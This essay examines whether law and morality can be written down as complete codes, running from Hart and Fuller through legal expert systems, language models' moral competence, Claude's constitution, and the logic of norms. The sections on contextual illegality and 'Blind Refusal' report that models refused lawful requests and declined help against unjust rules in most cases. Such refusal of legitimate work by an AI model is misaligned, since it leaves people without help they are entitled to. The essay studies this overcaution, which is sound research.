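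In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gave two reasons why legislators cannot settle every question in advance. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they have not fully decided what they want. In his example, legislators who banned vehicles from a park were thinking of cars and buses, and preferred quiet to the convenience of drivers. They had not considered whether children's pleasure in electric toy cars was worth a little noise. More careful drafting would not help, because the legislators had not decided that question. Defining a vehicle as anything with wheels would make the rule easy to apply, but it would unintentionally ban wheelchairs.

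The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that Hart had conceded too little. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) imagines patriots who want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is a standard vehicle, yet it is doubtful whether the rule against vehicles in the park should keep this one out. Fuller thought easy cases are easy because everybody can see roughly what a rule is for. A noisy car, for example, has to stay outside whether the park authority wanted quiet or safety.

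Fuller's other example concerns a fine for sleeping in a railway station. The police arrest a passenger who has nodded off sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning. They also arrest a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. Fuller suggests that a judge could fine the second man and release the first while remaining faithful to the law. A program connected to a perfect sleep detector would do the opposite. This is a problem for attempts to isolate a statute's vague phrases, as the coders of the British Nationality Act did, because "asleep" does not look vague.

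Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks that Fuller's examples work only because words have meanings apart from a rule's purpose. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought the rule applied. The truck is a puzzle because, unlike the poppies, it is a vehicle. Fuller has therefore shown that following the plain meaning can produce a bad result, not that there is no plain meaning to follow.

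In *Riggs v. Palmer*, decided in New York in 1889, Elmer Palmer had murdered his grandfather and stood to inherit under the will. The judges agreed that the statute, read literally, gave him the property, but the majority refused to let him have it. An encoding of the statute could have reliably returned the literal answer, but the judges would still have had to decide whether to accept it.

### Reasons that change sides

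Hart and Fuller disagreed about how to apply an existing rule. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy doubts that moral judgment needs general principles at all, a view called particularism. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), he bases this view on the claim that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. If Karli has borrowed a book from Jan, that is normally a reason to return it to Jan, but not if Jan stole it from a library. The pleasure an act gives usually counts in its favour, but a torturer's pleasure makes the torture worse.

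Dancy's view goes further than saying that some reasons outweigh others. W. D. Ross, whose theory of duties Dancy opposes, held that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, even when a stronger duty outweighs it. A program can represent Ross's view by giving each feature a fixed weight and adding the weights, as the restaurant advisor did for Maya and Tom. It cannot represent Dancy's view this way, because on his view a feature's weight, and even whether it is positive or negative, depends on what else is true. Thirty yes-or-no features can combine in more than a billion (2³⁰) ways, and a drafter could not rely on considering each feature separately.

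Codification is not impossible merely because a reason can support a conclusion in one case and count against it in another. Dancy observes that an object's looking red is a reason to think it red, unless the observer has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and vice versa. In *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), the logician John Horty showed how to formalise such cases exactly. One defeasible rule leads from "looks red" to "is red", and another withdraws that rule for anyone who has taken the drug. To show that codification is impossible, the particularist must therefore also claim that the circumstances that can reverse a reason are endless.

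Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith object that people learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases, which they could not do unless they had picked up some pattern. Particularists can reply that this may be a skill, like recognising a face, which people have without being able to state what they are responding to. The reply is plausible, but it weakens their conclusion because it allows that there may be a pattern which people cannot write down as principles.

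### Thick and thin rules

In *Rules* (2022), the historian Lorraine Daston distinguishes thick rules from thin ones, which helps identify where these difficulties will be serious. People are supposed to follow thin rules, such as an algorithm for long division, as they stand. Thick rules come with examples, caveats and exceptions, and the person applying them is expected to use judgment. For example, the sixth-century Rule of Saint Benedict gives each monk a daily measure of wine, but allows the superior to grant more when the work is heavy or the summer hot.

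According to Daston, thin rules work well where people have made the world uniform enough for them, for instance by standardising weights or railway timetables. The Highway Code's rule about stopping at a red light is thin because engineers have made all red lights alike. Its instruction to be considerate to other road users is thick. So is "living as a couple", which the programmers turned into a thin rule when they replaced it with six months of shared costs.

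A rule can seem simple until an unusual case arises. Schafer (2017), in *Formal models of statutory interpretation in multilingual legal systems*, discusses a treaty under which a carrier who loses goods owes their value at the place and time of collection. Thieves stole a thousand cases of whisky that a carrier was taking from Glasgow for export to Iran. Exported whisky is free of excise duty, but the theft made the sellers liable for £30,000 in duty. The whisky was worth either £7,000 or £37,000 in the warehouse, depending on whether "value" included a duty that nobody had yet had to pay. The official who first assessed the damages included the duty in the value, but Lord Denning excluded it on appeal.

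### How legal programs have handled open texture

Builders of legal software have known about this problem for decades. In *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems*, Bench-Capon and Visser divide the builders' responses into three types: writing more rules, comparing past cases, and fitting statistical formulas.

The Nationality Act program treated its definitions as complete and left the user to decide whether doubtful terms applied. Later systems used partial definitions, which list some conditions under which a concept applies and others under which it does not. For "couple", the first list might include being married and living together, and the second might include being strangers whom a letting agency put in the same flat. Anna and Ben meet neither condition, so the program gives no answer. Other systems let rules conflict, so that shared meals are a reason to call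 Anna and Ben a couple and separate bedrooms are a reason not to. The program then needs a way to resolve the conflict, such as a preference for the more specific rule or a statement of which reason outweighs the other. A coder has to supply that statement, and in doing so makes the judgment that was in dispute.

A system based on past cases works without definitions. The best known, HYPO, dealt with trade secrets. It compared cases along dimensions such as how many outsiders had learned the secret, since a claim gets weaker as that number grows. This resembles what lawyers do, but somebody still has to decide which features matter. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020) illustrates the risk with officials who notice that every "vehicle" in past cases travelled on land, had four wheels and could carry a person. If they used those features to apply a ban on vehicles in a park,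 they would have to admit helicopters and keep out wheelchairs. Schafer similarly objects that a program may correctly infer from earlier cases that a toy car is allowed, yet contain none of the reasoning that led judges to decide those cases as they did.

The statistical approach fits a formula to past decisions, so the formula summarises how cases were decided without showing whether those decisions were right. Researchers in the Netherlands analysed court rulings on what counts as "suitable employment" for people claiming unemployment benefit, and produced a list of weighted circumstances with a threshold. A similar formula for couples might give 3 points for shared rent, 2 for shared meals and −4 for separate bedrooms, and count anyone who scores 2 or more as part of a couple. All three apply to Anna, so she scores 1 and gets the supplement. If officials became harsher and programmers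 refitted the formula, separate bedrooms might count for only −2. Anna would then score 3 and lose the money, although no legislature had changed the law.

All three methods also depend on a person to describe the case. Someone has to enter whether Anna and Ben have "separated" before any rule or formula can use that fact.

### Competence without a code

Language models changed this, because a person can give them Anna's whole file in ordinary English. The philosopher Seth Lazar began a project on AI and moral skill in 2019 and found the systems of the time hopeless. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar recalls thinking that machine ethics was mostly a waste of time, with ludicrous proposals such as translating Kant's categorical imperative into programming languages. The systems could not pick out what mattered morally in a situation. That changed once developers trained language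 models to follow instructions, and Lazar's first conversations with ChatGPT were all about moral cases. The models seem to have gained much of their moral understanding by learning to predict text from the internet. Lazar considers it an open question why they learned good moral reasoning from data that contains so much bad reasoning.

Lazar's argument against relying on rules is close to Aristotle's, but it concerns software agents instead of judges. As agents take on more kinds of work, they may face far more situations than anyone could list. Any set of instructions will be incomplete and need interpretation, so the agents need what he calls normative competence, the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons.

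His laboratory has tested the first part of that ability. In April 2025 judges rated language models' moral analyses of twelve cases at least as highly as human ones, without knowing which were which. A later test asked models to pick out the morally relevant facts in 1,000 generated cases. Adding irrelevant material made little difference to strong models, though it made a very small one do much worse. In another project, philosophers had written marking schemes for moral dilemmas, and the best models scored 60–70% on them. When Lazar and a colleague asked models to write such schemes, the results matched the philosophers' by up to 89%. Lazar concludes that reasoning about a single written case is either solved or solvable.

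These results also bear on the dispute about particularism. A trained language model is a finite program, so if it judges new cases well, something finite can capture a good deal of moral judgment, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith would expect. But nobody can read the model's billions of numerical weights as a list of norms, and Dancy's followers can fairly say that the weights are not a code in any useful sense.

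*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and argues that most tests of these abilities have been poor. All but one of the papers tested the verdicts that models reached, and 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as the majority view of paid online workers. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, so there is usually no agreed answer to use as a standard. Nearly all the papers also used short, tidy cases in which the researchers had already picked out what was relevant, which Snoswell and colleagues estimate is 99% of the work.

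One proposal is to grade models the way people in a diverse society judge one another. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes only understandable mistakes. A model could side with either Clark or Davies and still get full marks, provided its reasons were good and it decided the next similar case in the same way. The proposal gives up objectivity of content as a test for most moral questions. It keeps a form of uniformity within each model but not between models, and somebody must still decide where the acceptable range ends.

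The effect of context is easier to check in law, where a change of setting can make a plainly lawful act plainly unlawful. *Evaluating Contextual Illegality* tests whether models notice when a pending investigation or a bankruptcy filing makes an ordinary corporate act unlawful. The best models consistently followed the lawful requests and refused the unlawful ones. Others did much worse in some scenarios, and some refused lawful requests.

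### Blind refusal

A model with normative competence should also recognise when a rule does not deserve obedience. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested this with 1,290 invented requests for help getting round a rule. The rule was a good one in some requests and had one of four defects or limits in the rest: the authority had no right to make it, its content was indefensible, officials applied it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason to be exempt. One example is a 1996 ban on six-foot satellite dishes, now applied to laptop-sized dishes in a place with no other internet service. Another is Hart's park again, with a parent who wants to bring in a child's motorised wheelchair.

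An AI model wrote the requests, and automated checks removed any in which the injustice was debatable or the method of evasion was a separate reason to refuse. Pattison and colleagues put the remaining requests to 18 model configurations from seven families and used GPT-5.4 to classify the answers. When the rule was bad or an exception was justified, the models failed to help in 75.4% of 19,430 responses. They still failed to help in 59.6% when the answer required no dangerous knowledge. They distinguished between rules to some extent, since they helped with only 4.2% of requests to evade good ones.

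Of the responses about bad rules or justified exceptions, 57.5% discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed. This figure is probably too high, because human reviewers found that GPT-5.4 gave credit for such discussion too readily. Even so, models often identified what was wrong with a rule but still declined to help. Helping more did not indicate better judgment, since Grok-4 helped with 58% of the requests about bad rules or justified exceptions but also with a third of those about good rules.

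"Refusal" here includes answers that offered sympathy or suggested an official complaint but gave no way round the rule. Someone who thinks people should normally appeal against a rule before evading it will consider some of these answers good. The models also all date from early April 2026 or before, and developers have since released stronger ones.

Lazar blames the GPT models' results on the written specification that OpenAI trains them to follow, which would make the finding evidence against codes. But every system in the study had learned its behaviour from data, and most understood enough to question the rule. The finding therefore also counts against relying on learned competence, since a machine can recognise a reason and fail to act on it. The study's design also gives codifiers some support, because Pattison and colleagues had to define 34 kinds of reason for disobeying rules in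 order to test judgment about them. In *Blind Refusal*, Philosophy of Computing's newsletter summary of the work, they say it is much harder to specify in advance the rules that should govern a model's answers. Their definitions support this, because they use phrases such as "excessive personal costs" that need judgment to apply.

### Claude's constitution

Anthropic has tried to combine judgment with a few fixed rules. *Claude's new constitution*, published in January 2026, explains why the company replaced the list of separate principles it had used to train its Claude models. The new document mostly gives reasons. Anthropic argues that a model needs to understand why it should behave in a certain way to behave well in situations nobody foresaw. It also worries that a model trained to follow a narrow rule, such as recommending professional help in every emotional conversation even when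 this doesn't help the person, might come to care more about protecting itself than about the person.

Anthropic generally prefers judgment to rules, but it kept firm rules, which it calls hard constraints, for some matters where a mistake could be catastrophic, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. It acknowledges that such rules make a model's conduct more predictable and easier to test. The constraints apply in flagrant cases, and Claude is to use its overall judgment in uncertain ones. This resembles Hart's division between core and penumbra. The constitution also says that, in a conflict, not undermining appropriate human oversight should generally take priority over Claude's other ethical aims, because Claude's values may be flawed in ways that neither it nor Anthropic has noticed.

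It is hard to say how much the approach has achieved. Lazar suspects it helped Claude work well as an agent across many kinds of task. In the study of blind refusal, Claude was among the models that best distinguished good rules from bad. Google's Gemini was too, although Lazar thinks Google's training, which is not public, puts less emphasis on moral reasoning.

### The codifiers' reply

Codifiers can grant that every rule has exceptions and still prefer rules, because the people or machines that look for exceptions also make mistakes. Suppose the couple rule gives the wrong result in 6 cases out of 100. Officials who are allowed to depart from it correct 4 of these but wrongly depart in 5 of the other 94, so they make 7 mistakes instead of 6. Schauer cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who defends formalism where it produces fewer errors, and adds that some people would call this kind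 of constraint by precise language "objectivity". On this view, the choice between rules and judgment depends on how good the judge is. People can measure that, and the answer may change as models improve.

Judgment is also harder to predict. In the seventeenth century the English lawyer John Selden complained that equity varied with the conscience of whoever was chancellor, as if the standard foot were the length of the chancellor's foot. Language models have the same problem. Lazar's laboratory asked them to choose between pairs of outcomes while gradually improving one of the two. Improving an outcome should never make a model less likely to choose it. The best models scored 70–80% for coherence on this test, compared with 10% for a model without the later stages of training. That is still low for a system that decides people's benefits.

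Many norms need little interpretation and can largely be stated in advance. Schafer gives the examples of rules that depend on whether someone earns more than £30,000 a year or whether a company employs more than 50 workers. Programs have long applied rules like these to tax returns and social security claims, and in most cases only the core meaning of the words matters. Doubts occasionally arise, such as whether a contractor counts as a worker, but they don't justify having a language model interpret the rules anew for every tax return.

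The codifiers' case is strongest when a decision goes against someone. If the program refuses Anna's claim and the benefits office publishes its code, she can find the line about six months of shared costs and argue that the legislature never enacted it. If a language model refuses her claim, she will receive a paragraph of reasons. But none of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed had checked whether a model's stated reasons were what led to its verdict. Anna could therefore refute every reason it gave and still not address the actual basis for the refusal.

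## Whether a code can cover every case without contradiction

A general rule covers cases its drafters never imagined. A tax on all income above a certain amount, for example, applies to people who are not yet born. So although sceptics are right that nobody can list in advance every situation a code will have to govern, the code need not leave any of them out. *Normative Systems* (1971), by the Argentine legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin, defines completeness and consistency precisely enough to check whether a particular set of norms has them.

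### Eight ways to acquire somebody else's house

Alchourrón (2000), in *Sobre derecho y lógica*, distinguishes two meanings of "case". The murder of Gandhi is an individual case, an event that happened once. Political murder is a generic case, a class of events that share certain properties. Legislators cannot foresee individual cases, but a code is complete if it has an answer for every generic case.

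Alchourrón and Bulygin's main example comes from the Argentine Civil Code. Suppose Tomás has possession of a house that Olga owns, and he transfers it to Rita. Whether Rita must return it to Olga depends on three properties: whether Tomás acted in good faith, whether Rita did, and whether Rita paid. Good faith here means roughly an honest and reasonably careful belief that the transfer was lawful.

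According to de Hoz (2009), in *El estudio de títulos desde la óptica jurisprudencial*, articles 2777 and 2778 let the owner, Olga, recover the house if only Tomás is in bad faith, if only Rita is, or if both are in good faith but Rita paid nothing. The table is based on the assumption that any one of these features is enough for Olga to recover the house, which also settles the cases that combine them. The last column shows what would happen if the legislature added a rule, invented for this example, that anyone who has paid for a house may keep it.

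| Case | Tomás in good faith | Rita in good faith | Rita paid | Must Rita return the house? | With the invented rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No answer | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes and no |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes and no |
| 6 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes and no |
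| 8 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Each transfer belongs to exactly one row. A set of norms is complete for a question if it gives an answer in every row, and consistent if it never gives incompatible answers in the same row. Case 1 is a normative gap. The invented rule fills this gap but creates three conflicts.

Argentina filled the gap in 1968 with a narrower rule, amending article 1051 to protect a buyer who both pays and acts in good faith. This avoids the conflicts in cases 3 and 7. But the conditions de Hoz lists for the amended article do not include the transferor's good faith. Read alone, the article would therefore let Rita keep the house in case 5, but the older articles require her to return it, so a judge would need a way to decide which prevails.

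With *n* yes-or-no properties there are 2ⁿ cases, so 20 properties give 1,048,576. The legislature can cover them with fewer rules than cases, because a rule that mentions only one property applies whatever the others are. Three rules settled seven of the eight cases above. If it also mattered whether Rita lived in the house, there would be sixteen cases, and the same three rules would settle fourteen.

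However, checking every row soon becomes impractical. A computer that examined a billion cases per second would need about 36 years for 60 properties. Logicians therefore use theorem provers, which look for contradictions without listing every case. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2014) explains how to use the prover Hyper to check whether a set of norms is consistent and whether a given norm follows from the others.

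In *Un caso difícil en el Código civil español*, Alonso applies the method to three articles of the Spanish civil code. In the example, Juan has to hand over a house to Pedro and wants compensation for what he spent on it. The articles distinguish necessary, useful and luxury spending, and possessors in good and bad faith, which makes six cases. Alonso finds no conflicts, one case that two rules settle in the same way, and one gap, since no rule covers a possessor in bad faith who has made a useful improvement.

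Alonso adds that the gap is in these three articles as he reads them, and that another article might fill it. Argentine lawyers disagreed about case 1 for similar reasons. Some held that it had an answer even before 1968, because article 3270 said that nobody can transfer a better right than they have, so Olga should recover her house. Others argued that the code had listed the cases in which owners recover their property, and that owners do not recover it in the case the code left out. People have to settle which norms belong to a code and what those norms mean before they can say whether it is complete.

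### What the law does not forbid

Some lawyers think the law cannot have gaps because it permits whatever it does not forbid. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen regarded this closure rule as a logical truth. If he was right, every legal system would be complete, however few rules it had.

Alchourrón and Bulygin replied that "permits" has two meanings. A code permits an act *weakly* if no norm forbidding the act follows from the code. It permits the act *strongly* if a norm permitting the act does follow. Rodríguez (1999), in *Lagunas axiológicas y relevancia normativa*, sets out the resulting dilemma:

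- With weak permission, the closure rule means that whatever the code does not forbid, it does not forbid. This is true of every code, even an empty one, and so fills no gaps.
- With strong permission, the closure rule means that wherever the code contains no prohibition, it contains a permission. This would fill the gaps, but it is true only if the legislature has enacted a norm to that effect, and it may not have.

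The argument seems right to me in its logic, though critics doubt that it matters in court.

Barca (2020), in *Mind the (legal) gap*, reports an objection from Juan Ruiz Manero and Juan Carlos Bayón, who argue that the two kinds of permission have the same effect for a judge. If no norm requires Rita to return the house, the judge must dismiss Olga's claim, whether or not some norm expressly allows Rita to keep it. On this view, the rules addressed to judges are complete even when the rules addressed to citizens are not.

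This may describe what many courts do, but it does not show that Kelsen was right. Ruiz Manero and Bayón themselves treat the duty to dismiss such claims as a norm that the legal systems of their own culture happen to share, so a legislature could leave it out. The choice of norm also determines who loses when the legislature has said nothing. "Dismiss every claim that no rule supports" favours Rita, while "owners keep their rights until a rule ends them" favours Olga. Similarly, a benefits office could make its code complete by adding either "pay nobody unless a rule grants payment" or "pay everyone in need unless a rule excludes them", but the two give opposite answers for a person in need whom no other rule covers.

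Software can add a closure rule to a code without anyone deciding that it should. The Nationality Act program used negation as failure, so it treated anyone it could not show to be a citizen as a non-citizen, whether or not Parliament had enacted such a rule.

Completeness is also worth little without consistency. Ratti and Rodríguez, in *On Coherence as a Formal Property of Normative Systems*, point out that in classical logic an inconsistent code is complete, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose a code implies both A, "Rita must return the house", and not-A. A implies "A or B", where B is any statement, such as "Rita must paint the house green". Since not-A also holds, B follows.

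Most legal rules are conditional, so a contradiction between them affects only the cases that meet their conditions. Alchourrón gives an example from the Louisiana Civil Code. Article 97 required minors to have their parents' consent to marry, which suggests that a marriage without it could be annulled. Article 112 said that such a marriage could not be annulled for that reason. The conflict affects only minors who marry without consent.

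A contradiction between two articles of a code is easy to miss. If p stands for "a minor has married without consent" and q for "the marriage is voidable", the articles might be written as p → q and p → ¬q. In ordinary logic these are consistent, and together they imply ¬p, that no minor has married without consent. A program that checked only whether both rules could be true would therefore miss the conflict. It has to assume p and then check for a contradiction.

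### Other things people call gaps

A code with a rule for every case can still leave a judge unsure which rule applies. Suppose a house passed to Rita years ago and nobody knows whether she paid for it. The code has one rule for buyers and another for people who receive gifts, but the judge cannot tell which applies to Rita. This is a gap of knowledge. Lawyers deal with such gaps by using presumptions, for example that a transfer was a gift unless someone proves payment.

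Suppose everyone knows that Rita paid a tenth of what the house was worth. A judge with all the facts may still be unsure whether this was a sale or a disguised gift. Alchourrón and Bulygin call this a gap of recognition. It comes from the vagueness of words, and closing it requires a sharper definition. Alonso borrows an example from a Spanish commentary, in which a lion's cage is a luxury for someone decorating a park, useful to a zoo, and necessary for someone with a lion beside them.

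Navarro, in *Lagunas de conocimiento y lagunas de reconocimiento*, doubts that these are two kinds of gap. Alchourrón and Bulygin held that a complete code has a solution for every individual case, including borderline ones. Navarro argues that this makes sense only if vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody knows. If so, the judge's doubt about Rita's small payment is also ignorance, and there is little reason to separate it from ignorance about whether she paid. But if the boundary does not exist, a code with an answer in every row may still have none for Rita. Joseph Raz took roughly that view. He denied that the law has gaps where it is silent, but thought vagueness made other gaps unavoidable.

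The remaining kind of gap is the most important for the dispute with sceptics. In a German case of 1927, a doctor had performed an abortion to save a pregnant woman who was suicidal. The criminal code punished abortion whatever the reason. The court said the code had a gap, filled it by extending an article on necessity, and acquitted the doctor. Alchourrón and Bulygin thought the code clearly made the abortion punishable, since the article on necessity covered only danger to the person acting or to a relative. In their view, the court had actually found that this answer ignored something that should have mattered.

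A property is relevant *in a code* if changing it, with everything else held constant, changes the outcome under the code. Whether it *ought* to be relevant is a value judgment. A code has an axiological gap, meaning a gap relative to a set of values, when it provides an outcome for a case but that outcome doesn't depend on a property that ought to be relevant.

If the legislature considered everything that mattered and still chose an unjust answer, its code has a defect but no gap. Someone who thinks the state should never reduce people's benefits for living as a couple is disagreeing with the rule in Anna's case, but someone who accepts the rule and thinks it should matter whether Ben shares his wages is alleging an axiological gap.

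Rodríguez adds that such an allegation need not express the speaker's own values. A law of Bologna punished anyone who drew blood in the streets, and the jurist Samuel Pufendorf held that it did not apply to a surgeon who opened the veins of someone who had collapsed there. A lawyer who agrees with Pufendorf may be making a factual claim that the legislators, given their own values, would have exempted the surgeon if they had considered the case. Such a claim is hard to prove, and Rodríguez warns that lawyers often present their own preferences as the legislature's.

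Aristotle's argument about exceptions is therefore compatible with normative completeness. The law of Bologna did settle the surgeon's case, since it required punishment. Adding properties that a code ignores can show that a rule was too crude, but it never creates a normative gap in a case the code already settles, because the old rule applies with or without those properties.

### The master system

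Alchourrón describes an ideal, which he calls the master system, in which general rules serve as axioms and judges deduce each decision from these rules and the facts. He traces it to three duties that modern law commonly imposes on judges: to decide every case within their jurisdiction, to give reasons for each decision, and to take those reasons from the law. Judges can always fulfil all three duties only if the law contains an answer to every case. In the strict version, the decision must also follow logically from general norms, except on matters such as the length of a sentence, where the law grants judges discretion.

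This shows that the duties presuppose completeness, not that any legal system is complete. Alchourrón and Bulygin hold that when a judge reaches a real normative gap, it is logically impossible to decide the case on the basis of existing law without changing that law.

The ideal is also politically attractive because it treats like cases alike, lets elected representatives control how disputes end, and lets people know their rights beforehand. Alchourrón calls it an ideal of maximum objectivity, though the objectivity it offers amounts to uniformity and some protection for impartiality. He says that it cannot guarantee justice, since unjust general rules yield unjust decisions, and that it leaves no room for equity.

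Alchourrón also distinguishes the master system from the master book, which is the collection of legal texts. The system consists of the norms the texts express, so two readings of one book give two systems. Clark and Davies read the same statute differently and so have different systems, each of which could be complete and consistent. The ideal therefore requires a book with exactly one clear reading. Hart called the ideal a "noble dream", and Alchourrón agrees that most of its unrealistic assumptions concern how texts are read.

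Redondo, in *Sobre la completitud de los sistemas jurídicos*, objects to the idea that whatever follows logically from the law is also law. Kelsen, Hart and Raz would say that a norm belongs to a legal system because somebody created it in the way other norms of the system prescribe. Redondo thinks Kelsen would deny that anyone can derive one norm from another by logic, while Raz would accept that they can. But none of the three counts a norm as valid merely because it follows from others. If they are right, a theorem prover can show what the enacted rules imply, but not whether a particular implication has legal force.

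### Whether norms can be premises

The master system assumes that logic applies to norms. In 1937 the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen questioned this, because the usual definition of validity depends on truth, and a command such as "close the door" is neither true nor false. It seems to follow that nobody can infer anything from a command, yet anyone told to close all the doors can work out that they should close each one.

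One reply is to reason about statements that report norms. "Argentine law requires Rita to return the house" is true or false even if the requirement itself is neither. Alchourrón and Bulygin studied gaps this way. Such statements do not behave quite like norms, however. Standard deontic logic, the best-known logic of obligation, treats "permitted" and "not forbidden" as equivalent. But Ratti and Rodríguez show that a code strongly permits exactly what it does not forbid only where it is complete and consistent. Standard deontic logic therefore describes a code that is already complete and consistent.

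It also has trouble with people who break the rules. It writes O(p) for "it ought to be that p" and uses two principles:

- K: if O(p → q) and O(p), then O(q).
- D: if O(p), then not O(¬p).

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm found an ordinary situation that these principles turn into a contradiction. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He doesn't go. With g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them", the derivation runs:

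1. O(g) (premise)
2. O(g → t) (premise)
3. ¬g → O(¬t) (premise)
4. ¬g (premise)
5. O(t) (from 1 and 2, by K)
6. O(¬t) (from 3 and 4)
7. Not O(¬t) (from 5, by D)

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other, although the story is coherent. Jones has failed in one duty, and a second duty applies because of that failure. Logicians call duties of the second kind contrary-to-duty obligations. Laws contain many of them, such as the duty to compensate people one has wrongfully injured.

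Rewriting the premises does not help. If line 2 becomes g → O(t), it follows from line 4 alone, since an ordinary conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. If line 3 becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from line 1. In the original story neither sentence follows from the others, so either change loses part of the story's meaning.

*Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning* (2014) describes running the program Hyper on the standard contrary-to-duty example. Hyper correctly reported that the example was inconsistent, but a legislator using it to check a code could not tell from such a report whether the fault was in the drafting or in the logic.

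### Norms as pairs

Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, does not assume that norms have truth values. It represents a norm as a pair (a, x), meaning that the code requires x under condition a. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) builds a version in which each pair is a rewriting rule, so applying a body of law to a situation means replacing facts with their legal consequences.

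Jones's norms become three pairs, where ⊤ is a condition that always holds:

- (⊤, g): he must go.
- (g, t): if he goes, he must tell them.
- (¬g, ¬t): if he does not go, he must not tell them.

*Obligations and permissions on selfextensional logics* (2024) defines a set of pairs as internally incoherent if two of them have the same possible condition but requirements that cannot both hold. No two of Jones's pairs have the same condition, so the set is coherent as written.

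The duties that follow from the pairs depend on the chosen rules of inference. One natural rule, strengthening the input, lets a norm apply in more specific conditions. It turns (⊤, g) into (¬g, g), so Jones must go even though he isn't going. Together with (¬g, ¬t), this gives him a duty to go and a duty not to tell. The contradiction disappears because the condition of (g, t) is false, so that pair has no effect.

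Another natural rule brings it back. Cumulative transitivity lets norms form a chain: from (a, x) and (a ∧ x, y), infer (a, y).

1. (⊤, g) and (g, t) give (⊤, t).
2. Strengthening the input gives (¬g, t).
3. This conflicts with (¬g, ¬t).

Wiles gives a simpler example of the problem with chaining. Chaining "you should work out daily" with "if you work out daily, you should eat plenty" produces "you should eat plenty", even for somebody who never exercises. Wiles therefore uses a modified rule that keeps both requirements, so the conclusion is "you should work out and eat plenty".

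The modified rule works only if the logic also drops the rule of weakening the output, under which a norm that requires x also requires anything x implies. With weakening, a duty to "work out and eat plenty" implies the unwanted duty to "eat plenty". Wiles's implementation includes both rules, so a user who applied them in turn would derive the unwanted duty. But without weakening, a program given the norm that a tenant must pay the rent and insure the flat could not derive that the tenant must pay the rent. The modified rule does not resolve Jones's case either, since a duty to go and tell still conflicts with a duty not to tell.

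Makinson and van der Torre's later work adds constraints, which set norms aside until what remains is compatible with the facts. For Jones, this leaves only the duty not to tell. The program then needs a separate record that he was supposed to go, or it will not detect that he failed to do so.

Wiles illustrates this problem with regulations for holiday cottages but does not try to resolve it. A cottage must have neither a fence nor a dog. If it has a dog, it must have both a fence and a warning sign. For a cottage with a dog, even the simplest input/output logic both requires and forbids a fence. Most readers would say that the dog's presence lifts the ban on fences but not the ban on dogs. The condition-obligation pairs that represent the norms do not express this, because they do not specify which norm overrides the other.

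### Exceptions and priorities

In defeasible deontic logic, each rule holds unless a stronger one defeats it, and a priority order determines which is stronger. In the law of Bologna, one rule requires punishing anyone who draws blood in the street, and another forbids punishing a surgeon who is treating a patient there. If the second has priority, a program applying them punishes an attacker but releases the surgeon. In ordinary logic, "if A then B" implies "if A and C then B", but this doesn't follow for a defeasible rule because C may be an exception.

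The same method handles Jones:

- r₁: Jones ought to go.
- r₂: If Jones ought to go, he ought to tell them.
- r₃: If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them.
- r₃ has priority over r₂.

Jones isn't going, so r₂ and r₃ both apply, and r₃ takes priority. He ought to have gone, and he ought not to tell his neighbours that he is coming. With the priority reversed, the result would be that he ought to tell them he is coming when he isn't. Both programs are consistent, so a consistency check could not detect the mistake in the second.

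The coder must also avoid treating a breach as an exception. The surgeon's work removes the reason for punishment, but Jones still has a duty to go even if he stays at home. The cottage regulations involve both kinds of case. Giving the rule about dogs priority would remove the conflict over the fence, but it would also permit the dog, because "neither a fence nor a dog" is a single norm and would be overridden as a whole. The coder first has to split it into a ban on fences and a ban on dogs.

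Lawyers have long used principles for ranking norms: a higher authority prevails over a lower one, a later law over an earlier one, and a specific rule over a general one. These principles can conflict, for instance when a general statute is passed after a more specific one, so someone has to rank them as well.

Even a complete ranking may not settle the result. *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (2017) examines three methods of reasoning with ranked norms, called Greedy, Reduction and Optimization. Suppose a caretaker has three standing orders. The local manager says to keep the heating on. The regional office, which outranks the manager, says to keep the windows open. Head office, which outranks both, says to keep the windows shut if the heating is on. Roughly, the methods work as follows:

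- Greedy repeatedly applies the highest-ranking order whose condition has already been met. Head office's order does not apply at first, so the windows open. The heating then goes on, and it is too late for head office's order to take effect. The result is heating on, windows open.
- Reduction compares the orders that directly settle the question of the windows, and head office outranks the regional office. The result is heating on, windows shut.
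- Optimization goes down the ranking and keeps each order that the caretaker can obey along with those already kept. It keeps the top two and drops the manager's. The result is windows open, with no duty to heat.

Each method is reasonable, and all three use the same orders and ranking. Two agencies could therefore encode a statute identically and still reach different decisions because their software resolves conflicts differently.

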